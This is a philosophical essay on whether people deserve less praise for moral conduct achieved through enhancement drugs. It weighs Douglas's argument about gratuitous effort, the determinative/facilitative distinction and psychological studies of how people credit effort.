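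Struggle seems most likely to lead to new ideas when a person isn't sure what is right, but James already knows that his bias is wrong. His colleague might still come across an argument, in the third year of reading, that the sentencing rules themselves are unjust, which James might never see if he relied on the drug. That advantage of the harder route would come from the reading rather than the effort, and James could take the drug and read too.

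Frank leaves open whether moral struggle is valuable in itself. If it is, there is always some reason to take the harder route, though probably a weak one. If struggle were valuable enough to outweigh serious drawbacks, parents would have a reason to give their children Felix's upbringing instead of David's, and David might have had a good reason to join the Klan. A small value could still decide between two otherwise equally good routes, but it could hardly justify leaving a judge biased for another year.

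### People who never had the choice

The argument about gratuitous effort applies only to people who could have taken an easier route and knew it. Felix had no drug, and neither did anyone else who has overcome a racist upbringing, because a drug as reliable as James's doesn't exist yet. Effort was the only way for these people to become fair, so it wasn't gratuitous. The argument is therefore compatible with praising them more than James.

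In another of Douglas's examples, Irvine and Jardine have roughly equal running ability and have trained equally hard. Both finish a marathon in just under three hours, much faster than either has run before. Irvine did it by pushing herself exceptionally hard, and Jardine by taking a permitted supplement that thickens the blood. Whether Irvine deserves more credit depends largely on whether she could have taken the supplement too. If she couldn't get it, she needed all that effort to run so fast. If she had a bottle at home, we would want to know why she didn't use it. In sport there may be a good reason, since Douglas suspects that part of the value of many sports lies in how much effort they take. That reason doesn't carry over to a trial, whose value doesn't come from how hard the judge finds it to be fair.

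A drug could also become available while someone is still working on himself. Before it goes on sale, James's colleague clearly needs to work on his prejudice. Until he hears that it is on sale, he still reasonably believes that he needs to do the work. If he goes back to his books after reading about the drug in the newspaper, that further work is gratuitous, provided the drug is as good as the newspaper says and he has no other moral reason to prefer the books.

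Learning of an easier route from a newspaper could make a man's effort worthless, even though he is doing the same work for the sake of the same defendants. Similarly, we admire someone who carries water up a hill to his elderly neighbour every day, but only until her house gets running water. If he knows about her tap and keeps carrying water, we may think he is stubborn or likes the exercise, but we won't think he is being more helpful than someone who just drops in to see her.

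The colleague might be avoiding the drug because a respectable but mistaken study has convinced him that it damages memory. Douglas's definition would count his effort as necessary, because he reasonably believes that the effort will make him a better judge, although Douglas remains open to excluding effort that rests on a false belief. Including it seems better, because the colleague is trying to protect defendants from a forgetful judge and isn't to blame for the study's mistake.

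How people who never had access to the drug compare with James depends on whether actual effort counts or only the effort limit. Suppose a colleague from an earlier generation needed 9 units of effort to become fair and James needed 1. If we look only at the credit for trying, e²/10, the colleague gets 8.1 and James gets 0.1. If we replace e with the effort limit, and James would also have exerted 9 units without the drug, both get 8.1. On this second measure, the colleague doesn't deserve more praise than James, despite having had a harder life.

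### What effort adds when there is a reason for it

If there is a good moral reason to take the harder route, an opponent of the drug might worry that his argument depends entirely on that reason and not on effort.

Imagine that the drug is scarce, and two biased judges leave their doses to colleagues who are too set in their ways to change by reading. Both judges then become fair by deliberation. One needs only a month because arguments persuade her easily, while the other needs three years of hard work. If the slower judge deserves more praise for becoming fair, the obvious explanation is her extra effort, since both had the same reason to go without the drug. On this view, a judge's reason for going without the drug determines whether her effort counts at all, and the amount of effort helps determine how much praise she deserves.

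Douglas can accept this. He allows that a drug may reduce what someone deserves if there were good independent reasons to make the effort it saves. But he denies that an appeal to effort can establish an objection to a drug when there is no other objection. An opponent who already has an objection can still add that people who heed it deserve more praise.

But this addition could be larger than Douglas suggests. A slight moral advantage might make the harder route the better one, and all the effort on it would then count. In the formula, Janette's marathon earns her 10 if there is no moral reason to run it, and 20 if there is slightly more moral reason to run it than not. So an opponent would need only a small objection to a drug to show that it causes a large loss of praise.

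It is hard to believe that a slight moral reason to make an effort could greatly increase the praise it earns. Suppose the organisers add their extra dollar and Janette has nothing morally better to do with her evenings. The dollar might make her training slightly worthwhile, but it would surely not double the worth of her gift. One solution is to give credit for effort in proportion to the strength of the moral reason for it, much as Maslen and colleagues multiply cost by the value of the goal. A small objection to a drug would then make only a small difference to praise.

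The other solution is to count the effort limit and ignore actual effort. The organisers' offer of a dollar didn't change Janette's limit, so her score stays the same. But this means that the judge who worked for three years deserves no more praise than the judge who needed a month, unless the quicker judge would have given up sooner.

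## Does it matter how much of the work the enhancer does?

James took a drug, while his colleague read and argued for years. A person could also do both, so that the drug caused only part of the improvement. If praise depends on what people contribute to their own improvement, it should matter how much they still have to do themselves.

Emma Gordon, Katherine Cheung, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp use this point to defend moral enhancement in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*. They accept that some imaginary enhancers would make moral improvement less of an achievement, but think the more realistic ones would not.

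### Alison and Beth

Alison and Beth both lose their tempers easily, hold petty grudges, give in to xenophobic impulses and cheat on their taxes and their partners. Both want to be better people, and both could take a pill that would instantly make them patient, forgiving, tolerant, honest and loyal. Alison declines it and spends years practising altruism and reading moral writings from different cultures, until moral reasons move her in a way they never used to. Beth can't be bothered with all that work, so she takes the pill and ends up with the same beliefs, attitudes and dispositions as Alison.

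Many readers will refuse to believe in such a pill, because what comes quickly may go quickly. Gordon and colleagues ask them to suppose that Beth's improvement really is as stable and deep-rooted as Alison's. Anyone who still thinks less of it may be relying on what they call the cheapened-achievement argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. When someone uses an enhancer to become morally better, her own effort and ability play less of a part in the improvement.
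2. How much praise a moral achievement deserves depends on the person's substantial use of her own effort and ability.
3. So someone who uses an enhancer deserves less praise for becoming better.

Versions of this argument are common in debates about sport and study drugs. A climber who reaches a summit on foot has achieved something that a helicopter passenger has not, although both see the same view. Harris and the philosopher Nicholas Agar add that we value achievements partly because we might have failed. Alison could have given up in her second year, but Beth's pill was certain to work.

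Moral improvement is only partly like climbing a mountain. Getting to a summit is usually worth little apart from the climb, but Alison's partner probably cares more about whether she stops cheating than about how she does it. Gordon and colleagues suggest that people may find it odd to speak of moral achievements at all, since we should improve for others' sake and not to win congratulations. But someone who improves for others' sake can still deserve congratulations.

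The example is unfair to Beth because it makes her lazy. We would think much better of her if she took the pill to stop hurting her partner straight away, and would have worked for years had there been no pill. The example also counts against Alison, because she turned down a pill that would have had the same result. By Douglas's argument, much of her effort may have been gratuitous. Gordon and colleagues suggest in a footnote that choosing one's own slow, praiseworthy improvement over a quick and effective treatment could be "a kind of moral narcissism". The argument is strongest if we suppose that Alison has never heard of the pill and that Beth really is lazy. Then Alison plainly deserves more credit than Beth for becoming honest.

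### Becoming better and acting well

It doesn't follow that Alison deserves more credit for being honest afterwards. Suppose that a year later the tax office sends each woman £500 by mistake. Neither feels tempted to keep it, and each returns it because it isn't hers. Since the example gives them the same attitudes and dispositions, they have the same motive and would have gone to the same trouble to return the money. If one deserves more praise for returning it, it can only be because of how she became honest.

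The cheapened-achievement argument doesn't show that this history matters. It is mainly about the achievement of becoming a better person, and Gordon and colleagues only briefly mention the later achievements this makes possible. To extend it, an opponent would have to add that some of the credit for a good act comes from the work that formed the person's character. Maslen and colleagues do give Usain Bolt credit for his years of training when he wins a race easily. But if Alison got credit for her years of work once when she became honest, and again every time she returned money or kept a promise, the same work would be counted hundreds of times. A woman whose parents raised her to be generous did no such work, and her gifts still deserve praise.

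Douglas asked about the worth of enhanced conduct, so James's critics need the extended version. James may deserve full credit for passing a fair sentence even if he deserves little for losing his bias.

### Reading Tolstoy with a pill

Gordon and colleagues reply to the argument differently. They distinguish determinative enhancers, which bring about a moral change by themselves, from facilitative enhancers, which help only if the person also reflects, learns or practises. Beth's pill is determinative, and they accept that it probably lessens the value of her improvement. A facilitative enhancer still requires effort and ability, and may give people more opportunity to use them. The argument's first step is about enhancers in general, so it is false if facilitative enhancers are possible.

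Robert Sparrow wrote that someone who reads Tolstoy arguably learns reasons to be less judgmental, while someone who takes a pill "has merely caused their sentiments to alter". He explains the worry behind this in *Better living through chemistry*. When we praise someone for helping a person in need, we assume she would not have felt the same urge if there had been no need. A whisky might give a man the courage to do the right thing once, but it doesn't make him a better person, since it could make him just as bold in a bad cause. Sparrow thinks it would take a remarkable drug to make people love only what deserves their love.

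In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu reply with the example of someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that makes the book's moral lessons "more apparent or more compelling". She still has to read the book and think about it, and her reasons come from Tolstoy, not the drug. They recommend using a drug only alongside established forms of moral learning, and only if it leaves room for critical reflection, has been thoroughly researched and is taken with valid consent. They don't claim that any existing drug meets all these conditions.

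Making a lesson easier to see is very different from making it more compelling. Suppose the reader puts down *Anna Karenina* and picks up a racist pamphlet. If the drug helps her see what is true in a book, she should find the pamphlet no more convincing than before, and perhaps less. But if it makes whatever she reads more compelling, she could end up believing the pamphlet, and Sparrow's complaint would be justified. This is a realistic worry about psychedelics, because Gordon and colleagues list increased suggestibility among the drugs' risks.

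Sparrow also contrasts drugs with teachers. Moral education works mostly through language, so a teacher should be ready to justify what she teaches, and a pupil's objection may change the teacher's mind. Nobody can argue with a pill in this way, which is a good reason to worry about giving drugs to other people. Sparrow is much less troubled by people who change their own dispositions. He remarks that Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song, could instead have drunk enough wine that he couldn't stand. James doesn't need to argue with his pill, because he took it for a purpose he already accepted.

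### The man who loses his temper

An anonymous reviewer of *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* raised a harder case. Someone who is quick to anger probably can't think clearly about moral reasons once he has lost his temper. If a drug directly made him less angry, he could think before acting. The drug looks determinative because it produces the calm by itself, but it also looks facilitative because it makes reflection possible.

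Gordon and colleagues answer by dividing the credit. The man can't take credit for becoming calmer, though perhaps he can for deciding to do something about his temper. He can also take credit for any further improvement he makes by thinking about moral reasons now that he is calm. Their real-life example is a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who is prone to violent outbursts. He takes methylphenidate and finds he can consider the long-term consequences of his actions because he no longer reacts so angrily.

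Imagine a father who shouts at his son whenever the boy spills something. On his first morning on the drug, the boy knocks over a glass of milk and the father doesn't shout. He deserves little praise for this, since he isn't angry. But because he isn't shouting, he notices that his son is already apologising and looks frightened. He thinks about it on the way to work, talks to the boy that evening, and starts to wonder whether his employees are frightened of him too. Another man on the same drug might have stopped shouting without thinking about any of this.

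The same drug can therefore be determinative for one change and facilitative for another. The father's drug calmed him by itself but only helped him understand his son. Similarly, James's drug removes his aversion by itself, but James still has to listen to witnesses and compare one defendant's record with another's.

James, unlike the father, already knew that his bias was wrong, so he arguably had nothing left to learn, and the drug seems to have done all the work that remained. Even so, that work may have been a small part of the whole. Suppose a pianist who has practised a sonata for years develops a cramp in her hand. An injection cures the cramp, and she plays beautifully that evening. She couldn't have done it without the injection, but her playing owes far more to the practice. The same injection wouldn't enable someone who had never had a piano lesson to play the sonata. Likewise,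 a judge who didn't care about fairness might lose his racial aversion and still be careless with defendants of every race.

Beth is more like someone who learns the whole sonata from an injection, because the pill gives her moral beliefs and attitudes as well as a calmer temper. The pill does much more than directly modulate an emotion in Douglas's sense. So we can think Beth's improvement came too easily without thinking the same of James's.

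### What the person still has to do

Gordon and colleagues give three examples of facilitative enhancement: psychedelic drugs, virtual reality and an AI assistant. A person who uses a psychedelic has to prepare for the session, then reflect on whatever seemed true during it, discuss it with other people and practise acting on it. Gordon and colleagues cite interviews with people who took psilocybin in a trial of a treatment for smoking, one of whom said, "I don't think I changed my values, just remembered more of them." That sounds like someone returning to her own reasons, but the evidence is a few people's accounts of giving up cigarettes, and what feels like an insight can be mistaken.

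The effects of psychedelics also depend on the user's personality, expectations and surroundings. Some people have kept their authoritarian views after taking them, and others have become radicalised. Gordon and colleagues think this supports their view that psychedelics facilitate moral change rather than determine it. But a drug's effects can be unpredictable even when the user contributes nothing to them. If Beth's pill worked on only half the people who took it, it would no longer guarantee success, but the people it worked on would have contributed no more than she did.

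A virtual-reality headset can show someone a refugee camp as if she were standing in it, but she still has to imagine what life is like there and work out how she should act in response. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dunivan's team compared two virtual-reality films, one of them about refugee children. The team found no evidence that the refugee film directly increased empathy or compassion, but its viewers' moral reasoning shifted from personal interest towards principles that apply beyond their own group. This shift in reasoning doesn't show that anyone treated refugees better.

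Lara and Deckers call their proposed AI assistant Socratic. It would ask the user questions, provide information and point out flaws in her arguments, without favouring any ethical view. The user would have to think through her answers, and she could reject the assistant's advice before deciding.

Only the psychedelics act directly on people's emotions. Harris would have little reason to object to the AI assistant, which is more like a tutor than a drug. The headset works through what its wearer sees and thinks about. These two examples suggest that new technology needn't make moral improvement less worthy, but an opponent of direct emotional modulation could agree with that.

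Even an enhancer meant to be facilitative might sometimes improve someone without effort on her part, if she suddenly saw things in another light and was a better person from then on. Gordon and colleagues reply that praise depends on a commitment to a worthwhile goal that involves sacrifice, as Maslen and colleagues argue, and not on effort as such. They use Sartre's example of a man who must choose between joining the French Resistance and staying at home to look after his mother. He might decide instantly and easily, but he gives up something important either way. A person who improves without effort may likewise give up some of her own interests or projects.

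This is a reasonable reply, but it also supports giving Beth credit. By taking a pill that will make her honest, she knowingly gives up all the money she would have saved by cheating on her taxes for the rest of her life. If credit depends on how much a person gives up, she may deserve a good deal of it for taking the pill, even though the pill does the rest. It would then matter much less whether an enhancer was determinative or facilitative.

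### Active and passive interventions

In their *Reply to Simon Gaus*, the ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer (2015) defend a similar distinction between active and passive interventions. An active intervention requires a person to practise moral behaviour or appropriate emotional responses, or to engage in moral reasoning, and to be aware of doing so. A passive intervention works without her involvement, and needn't involve drugs. In their *Reply to Elizabeth Shaw*, Focquaert and Schermer describe subliminal messages as completely passive. That description would apply to the television in Douglas's example of the man who wants more sympathy for the global poor.

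Focquaert and Schermer are concerned with autonomy and identity, not praise. Some Parkinson's patients who receive deep brain stimulation, through electrodes in the brain, seem not to notice that their personality has changed, and people can't assess a change they haven't noticed. Focquaert and Schermer think passive interventions can be acceptable if people choose them freely. They also recommend warning people about such changes beforehand and counselling them afterwards.

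The philosopher Simon Gaus objects, in a comment printed with the reply to him, that active participation in one's own moral enhancement is "either rare or worthless". He argues that it is rare if people must know they are taking part in their own moral improvement, because children who learn from role models usually don't know this. If they don't have to know, participation gives them no protection, because they can't refuse to take part in something they don't know is happening.

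Focquaert and Schermer accept that active participation requires awareness, but they deny that effective moral education is passive. They say it would be odd if people could improve their moral reasoning through a largely passive process. Their view is plausible for reasoning, but less so for character. A girl may become honest because her grandmother never lied to her, although neither of them thought of it as a lesson.

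Gaus also questions whether gradual change is better. A person in therapy can judge its early effects and stop if she doesn't like them, which seems to give her more control than a single operation would. But by the tenth session, the first nine may have changed the person deciding whether to continue. Someone who agrees to a whole treatment in advance at least knows that the treatment hasn't influenced her decision. In this respect, James's choice to take the drug may be more independent than his colleague's later choices to keep reading.

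In a comment, the legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw points out that drugs can work gradually and that other methods sometimes work suddenly. She imagines weekly injections that slightly strengthen a person's empathy over several months, and a reckless driver who changes permanently after hearing one talk by the victim of a road accident. His change is sudden and he may be unable to undo it, but nobody would worry about his autonomy. Shaw thinks the important difference is that the talk gave him good reasons to change. A direct intervention doesn't do this, so respecting a person's autonomy requires that they consent to it beforehand and can endorse it afterwards.

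The driver is also a useful test for praise because he did almost nothing to improve himself. Perhaps he went to the talk only because a court sent him. He deserves little credit for becoming careful, but if he now slows down near a school because he is thinking of the children, he seems to deserve as much praise as someone who took years to learn the same care. Unlike the talk, the drug didn't provide a reason to act well, but James already had one.

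In reply to Shaw, Focquaert and Schermer say they think people can and should change their moral beliefs by reasoning, but that empathy and self-control are more complicated. A person can decide for moral reasons to become more empathetic without being able to reason herself into it. She may need practice, or perhaps a passive intervention. James's colleague lost his aversion by reading and arguing, but someone else could understand every argument and still feel the aversion.

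### A drug that makes its user work

Distinguishing determinative from facilitative enhancers means conceding part of the objection in the case of direct emotional modulation. If a drug alone weakens James's aversion, he can't take much credit for that. Gordon and colleagues could avoid this concession by recommending only drugs that require their users to do some work, but the work would need a purpose.

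Suppose a company sells two versions of James's drug that produce the same results. One works by itself, while the other works only if the user also writes in a diary for an hour every night. If effort makes facilitative enhancers better, James should buy the diary version. But the extra hour would be gratuitous, like the struggle with the bugs that Kerr had a colleague put in her software, so by Douglas's argument it would earn him no praise.

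The diary would be worth keeping if James learned something from it, for instance that he is too quick to believe police officers. He could then become fairer in ways the drug alone would not have made him, and take credit for that. But he could also take the version that works by itself and keep a diary anyway.

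## Do people give enhanced conduct less praise?

If James bought the version of the drug that made him keep a diary, other judges might think better of him, even if the diary taught him nothing. Philosophers on both sides have relied on guesses like this about what people admire. Kass thought that achievements due to drugs seem to have little worth, and Douglas expects his readers to see nothing admirable in David's detour through the Ku Klux Klan. Psychologists have tested some of these guesses, but not Douglas's guess about David.

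### The pill and the reading list

The study closest to James's case appeared in *Bioethics* in 2024, and Douglas was one of its three authors. Earlier research had suggested that people often give less praise for what someone does with the help of a cognition-enhancing drug. Douglas and his colleagues tested whether the same was true of moral improvement. They compared good acts by people who had used biomedical moral enhancement with similar acts by people who had improved in traditional ways, such as through moral self-education. Participants thought the enhanced people's acts deserved less praise.

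Ordinary opinion seems to favour Douglas's opponents on this point, at least when people compare someone like James with someone like his colleague. This doesn't show how they would compare James with David, who always found it fairly easy to do right.

Douglas and his colleagues concluded that people give enhanced conduct less praise mostly because they think it took less effort. Dislike of moral bioenhancement itself did not seem to explain the difference.

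A simple comparison between a pill-taker and a hard-working reader could not separate these explanations, because the pill-taker differs from the reader in both ways at once. It helps to imagine four judges who all end up equally fair:

| How the judge became fair | If people dislike the drug | If people value effort |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, little effort | Less praise | Less praise |
| Drug, years of hard practice | Less praise | Full praise |
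| Reading, little effort | Full praise | Less praise |
| Reading, years of hard work | Full praise | Full praise |

The two explanations lead to different predictions only for the judges in the middle rows. If people admired the judge who took the drug and then practised for years, but not the one who changed after reading a single novel, effort would be the better explanation.

Researchers can also use participants' ratings to estimate how much of the difference in praise comes from perceived effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the reader 6 out of 7 for both praise and effort, and the pill-taker 5 for praise and 3 for effort. Suppose also that, among people judging the same character, each extra point of perceived effort goes with an extra 0.3 points of praise. The 3-point difference in effort would account for 0.9 of the 1-point difference in praise, leaving only 0.1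 points that dislike of the drug could explain.

The weakness of this method is that dislike can affect the effort ratings themselves. Someone who disapproves of the pill may decide that anyone who takes it must be lazy. *How Pills Undermine Skills*, a set of studies on cognitive enhancement, reports that people who opposed the use of enhancers in competition gave the enhanced winner's skill less credit for the win, especially if they cared a lot about fairness. Their moral view of the drug seems to have influenced their view of what the winner had contributed. Something similar could happen with effort, and the safest way to rule it out is to tell participants exactly how hard each person worked.

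A man who has spent years educating himself morally probably understands morality better than he did, and he has shown that he cares about it. Participants who say that he made more effort may also be thinking partly of his understanding or his commitment. On Maslen and colleagues' account, commitment earns praise separately from cost, so it matters whether participants mean effort, understanding or commitment.

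Participants were judging what a person did after becoming better, but the effort they found lacking was the effort of becoming better. They seem to give later acts credit for that earlier effort, as the extended version of the cheapened-achievement argument requires. Perhaps they think Alison's years of work make every later honest act more praiseworthy. Or perhaps they think her honesty is more likely to be sincere than Beth's, because they know how hard she worked for it. If so, they might change their minds about Beth once they were sure she was equally sincere.

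### Alex and the smart pills

Much of the earlier research is about students and workers who take drugs to think better. In *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, Faber, Savulescu and Douglas (2016) analysed the answers of 94 Americans who had never used such drugs. The participants read about Alex, a student who takes "smart pills" while preparing for his exams because he hopes to think faster and more clearly. They then rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7.

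About 59% thought taking such drugs was unacceptable, and about 60% thought it was unfair or cheating. They were almost evenly divided on whether success in the exams would be a "hollow achievement". But 51% agreed that Alex would deserve praise if he did well, and only 33% disagreed. So at least nine of the 94 must have thought both that the drug was unacceptable and that Alex would deserve praise for succeeding with it.

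Faber and colleagues also asked which other judgements best predicted disapproval of the drug. Perceived unfairness alone explained about 36% of the variation in disapproval. Adding hollowness and lack of desert raised this only to 39%, not a significant improvement. People who thought Alex's success undeserved did tend to object to the drug, but that judgement had almost no predictive power once the researchers took unfairness into account.

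This doesn't show that desert is irrelevant. The two judgements were strongly correlated (r = 0.77), and a sample of 94 is small for separating their effects. People may object to the drug because they think it is unfair, and think it is unfair because they believe Alex doesn't deserve his marks. Faber and colleagues say that their data fit this explanation as well as the simpler one, that only unfairness matters.

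Everyone in that sample read about a student who took the pills, so the figures can't show whether Alex would have got more praise without them. Douglas describes other experiments by Faber's group that made this comparison. When someone had taken an enhancer, people attributed the success less to that person and considered it less deserved. The two sets of results are compatible, since someone can deserve less praise than another person and still deserve a lot of it.

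"Deserve" is also ambiguous in a questionnaire. Douglas points out that someone who buys the winning lottery ticket deserves the prize in the sense that she is entitled to it, even if she is a bad person who has already had more than her share of luck. In another of his examples, Acheson wins a place on a doctoral programme with the help of a drug, and Baird wins one by preparing conscientiously. Someone who says that Acheson doesn't deserve her place may mean that she broke the spirit of the rules or took a place from another candidate. A question about praise is harder to interpret in this way, so the item about Alex is more useful than a question about his marks would have been.

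Exams are a doubtful guide to James's case. Other students may lose out if Alex does well, and he takes a prescription medicine for a purpose doctors did not intend. *How Pills Undermine Skills* found that people still had fairness concerns about competitive use when the drugs were described as legal, accessible and affordable, so rule-breaking can't fully explain the hostility to smart pills. But nobody loses a place or a prize when James passes a fair sentence. If unfairness accounts for most of the hostility, much of it should disappear when the drug makes someone treat others better.

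### Objecting to the pill

People still give enhanced conduct some praise. In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old school bully who could join a four-week programme to increase his empathy. Half the versions of the story described a daily pill based on the natural hormone oxytocin, and the others a daily video game. The researchers described both as equally safe and effective.

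On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the video game was 42 points higher than support for the pill, a very large difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. People were also much less willing to join such a programme themselves if it used the pill, so the result isn't only about giving drugs to children.

Playing a video game for four weeks involves little moral struggle, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain much of this. Of the participants' 202 comments against the programmes, about a third were that drugs should not be used for this purpose. In another 18%, participants called the programme superficial, meaning that it treated symptoms instead of causes or offered no lasting solution. They made this complaint more often about the pill, and Harris has the same suspicion about direct modulation. These participants doubted whether the boy would really stop bullying people, which is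 a separate question from how much credit he would deserve if he did.

People also worried about the pill's safety, although they were told it was as safe as the game. Such doubts are a problem for any experiment that asks people to assume that two methods work equally well. If participants in a study of praise suspect that the enhanced person will soon go back to his old ways, they may praise him less for that reason, even if they are told otherwise.

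The way a drug is described can make a big difference to how people judge its use. In an earlier study by other researchers, people thought it less acceptable to bring about love with a "revolutionary pill" that was 100% reliable than with psychological therapy, partly because the resulting love seemed less authentic. *Moral Attitudes Toward Pharmacologically Assisted Couples Therapy* (Buyukbabani, Earp and colleagues, 2024) replaced the pill with more realistic cases, such as couples therapy assisted by MDMA, and found much higher ratings of acceptability and authenticity. Beth's pill resembles the revolutionary one. People might well judge someone more kindly if they took a drug as part of a longer attempt to change, though this study measured views of love, not moral praise.

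Authenticity matters especially for moral traits. In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, found that young, healthy people were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) reports that, of 19 traits, people ranked reflexes as the least fundamental and empathy and kindness as the most. Their most common worry about enhancing the more fundamental traits was losing their authenticity.

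Someone who wouldn't take a kindness pill may think she is already kind enough, and she needn't think less of a kind act by someone who took one. People's reluctance also seems to depend on what they think the drug does to the self. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertising slogans that described a drug as enabling their fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people no longer preferred enhancing less fundamental traits to enhancing more fundamental ones. James could honestly describe his drug as enabling, since he already wants to be fair and the drug removes what stops him.

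More recent studies also measure acceptability. *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, a 2025 survey, reports that people found military enhancements much less acceptable when they involved drugs or brain-computer interfaces, and more acceptable when they were reversible. Familiarity may reduce such objections. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues found that people made less of a moral distinction between treating patients and enhancing healthy people when an intervention was in common use. None of their examples involved moral improvement, so it remains a guess that people would get used to judges taking propranolol to be fairer, as they have to office workers drinking coffee.

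### Justin and Mark

People may give James less praise because he made less effort. The psychologist Jared Celniker and his colleagues ran eight studies, with 5,502 participants, on why people care about effort. The studies covered paid work, fitness and charitable fundraising. In the abstract of *The moralization of effort* (2022), they write that "displays of effort signal moral character".

In *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, the replication in Germany and Mexico, participants read about Justin and Mark, who make the same widgets in the same factory. Each makes about six widgets an hour, 96% of which work. Both go as fast as they can, but the job is easy for Justin and hard for Mark. The researchers analysed answers from 682 people, after excluding some participants, including anyone who hadn't noticed that Mark was working harder.

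Participants rated Mark slightly higher than Justin for traits such as honesty (5.23 compared with 4.95 out of 7) and traits such as dedication (5.72 compared with 5.48). These differences are 0.31 and 0.23 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.42 and 0.76 in the original experiment. Age made little difference, although the researchers had expected younger people to be less impressed by unproductive effort.

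Nothing in the story suggests that Mark is more honest than Justin, so people seem to be guessing at Mark's character in general, not just crediting his hard work. Their answers about pay support this. If they thought Mark's effort made him more deserving, they might have wanted him to earn more, but the Germans proposed about the same hourly wage for both men and the Mexicans proposed slightly more for Justin. Celniker called the pay results "interesting and a little perplexing" in a review published with *Are people who exert more effort in a task* (Fillon, 2025).

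*Is it Worth the Hustle?* also describes two experiments with lost wallets that support the same conclusion. Bigman and Tamir found that people thought better of someone who tried harder to return a wallet, even if he never found the owner, but thought worse of someone who put more effort into doing wrong. A burglar who spends all night on a lock gets no credit for hard work, because his persistence shows how much he wants to steal, just as the other man's shows how much he wants to help. Berry and Lucas found that praise for the helper stops growing when he goes far beyond what people expect, for example by returning to the spot where he found the wallet three days in a row.

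Effort should matter less to observers who already have good evidence of someone's character. This is one reason to study care as well as paid work, as *See me, judge me, pay me* does. People may already think well of someone who looks after an elderly relative without pay, so they might learn little more about her character from hearing that she finds it hard. Likewise, a judge's choice to take a drug to rid himself of racial bias may already be good evidence of his character, so how hard he tried may matter less to observers.

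The preference for effort can also affect how people compare gifts. Johnson and Park (2021), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, found that people consider donating time more praiseworthy than donating money, even when both require about the same sacrifice and people correctly believe that the money helps more people. This seems to be because they think the person who gives time is more emotionally invested. So even when people call an act more praiseworthy, rather than just saying that they like the person, they may be inferring what she cares about.

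### Is any of this effort pointless?

The case of Justin and Mark isn't evidence against Douglas, even though people gave Mark credit for effort that made his widgets no better. Mark's effort isn't gratuitous, because he has no easier way to make six widgets an hour and would make fewer if he stopped trying. He is in the same position as Felix, who could not have become a decent person without a struggle, and Douglas's argument allows us to praise both.

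A better test is a case that Azim Shariff, a psychologist who studies the moralisation of effort, describes in Research2Reality. Suppose software can do a medical scribe's job without any human effort, but the scribe still types up every consultation by hand, no faster and no more accurately than the software. If people think better of him than of a colleague who lets the software do it, they are giving credit for effort that does no good.

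Shariff explains why people might praise enhanced conduct less. Someone who works hard at a meaningless task seems likely to do a fair share of any other task, and so seems a good person to cooperate with. Douglas similarly explains that Kerr's struggle with faulty software impresses people because it suggests a high effort limit. Neither explanation requires effort to be valuable in itself.

A defender of Douglas could give this reply whatever kind of effort people praised, claiming that they were really judging character, and then no result could count against Douglas. But the two views make different predictions if participants already know how committed each person is. Suppose they are told that James and his colleague would both have spent five years reading to become fair, and that both have proved this commitment by persevering with something equally hard. James takes the drug. His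 colleague hears about it and has no moral reason to avoid it, but chooses the books anyway. If effort matters only as evidence of commitment, participants who believe the story should praise both men equally for the sentences they pass afterwards.

If they still preferred the colleague, that would be some evidence against Douglas's argument. He relies partly on his readers finding it puzzling that needless effort should earn credit, and his argument would be weaker if most people who understood the case didn't find it puzzling.

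It wouldn't settle the matter, though, because people go on using a rule of thumb after it has stopped being useful. Hard work is usually a good sign in a colleague or a neighbour, and we rarely know for certain what someone would have done if things had been harder. People used to admiring effort could easily keep doing so after being told, in a single questionnaire, that it gives no further information. A majority can also be wrong about what people deserve, as when people have thought someone more deserving because of his family or his looks.

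Experiments are more useful for finding out what an intuition responds to. If people give enhanced conduct less praise because they assume the enhanced person couldn't be bothered to try, their intuition may be right about Beth, who took her pill out of laziness. But it gives us no reason to think less of a version of James who took the drug after years of trying and failing to lose his bias.
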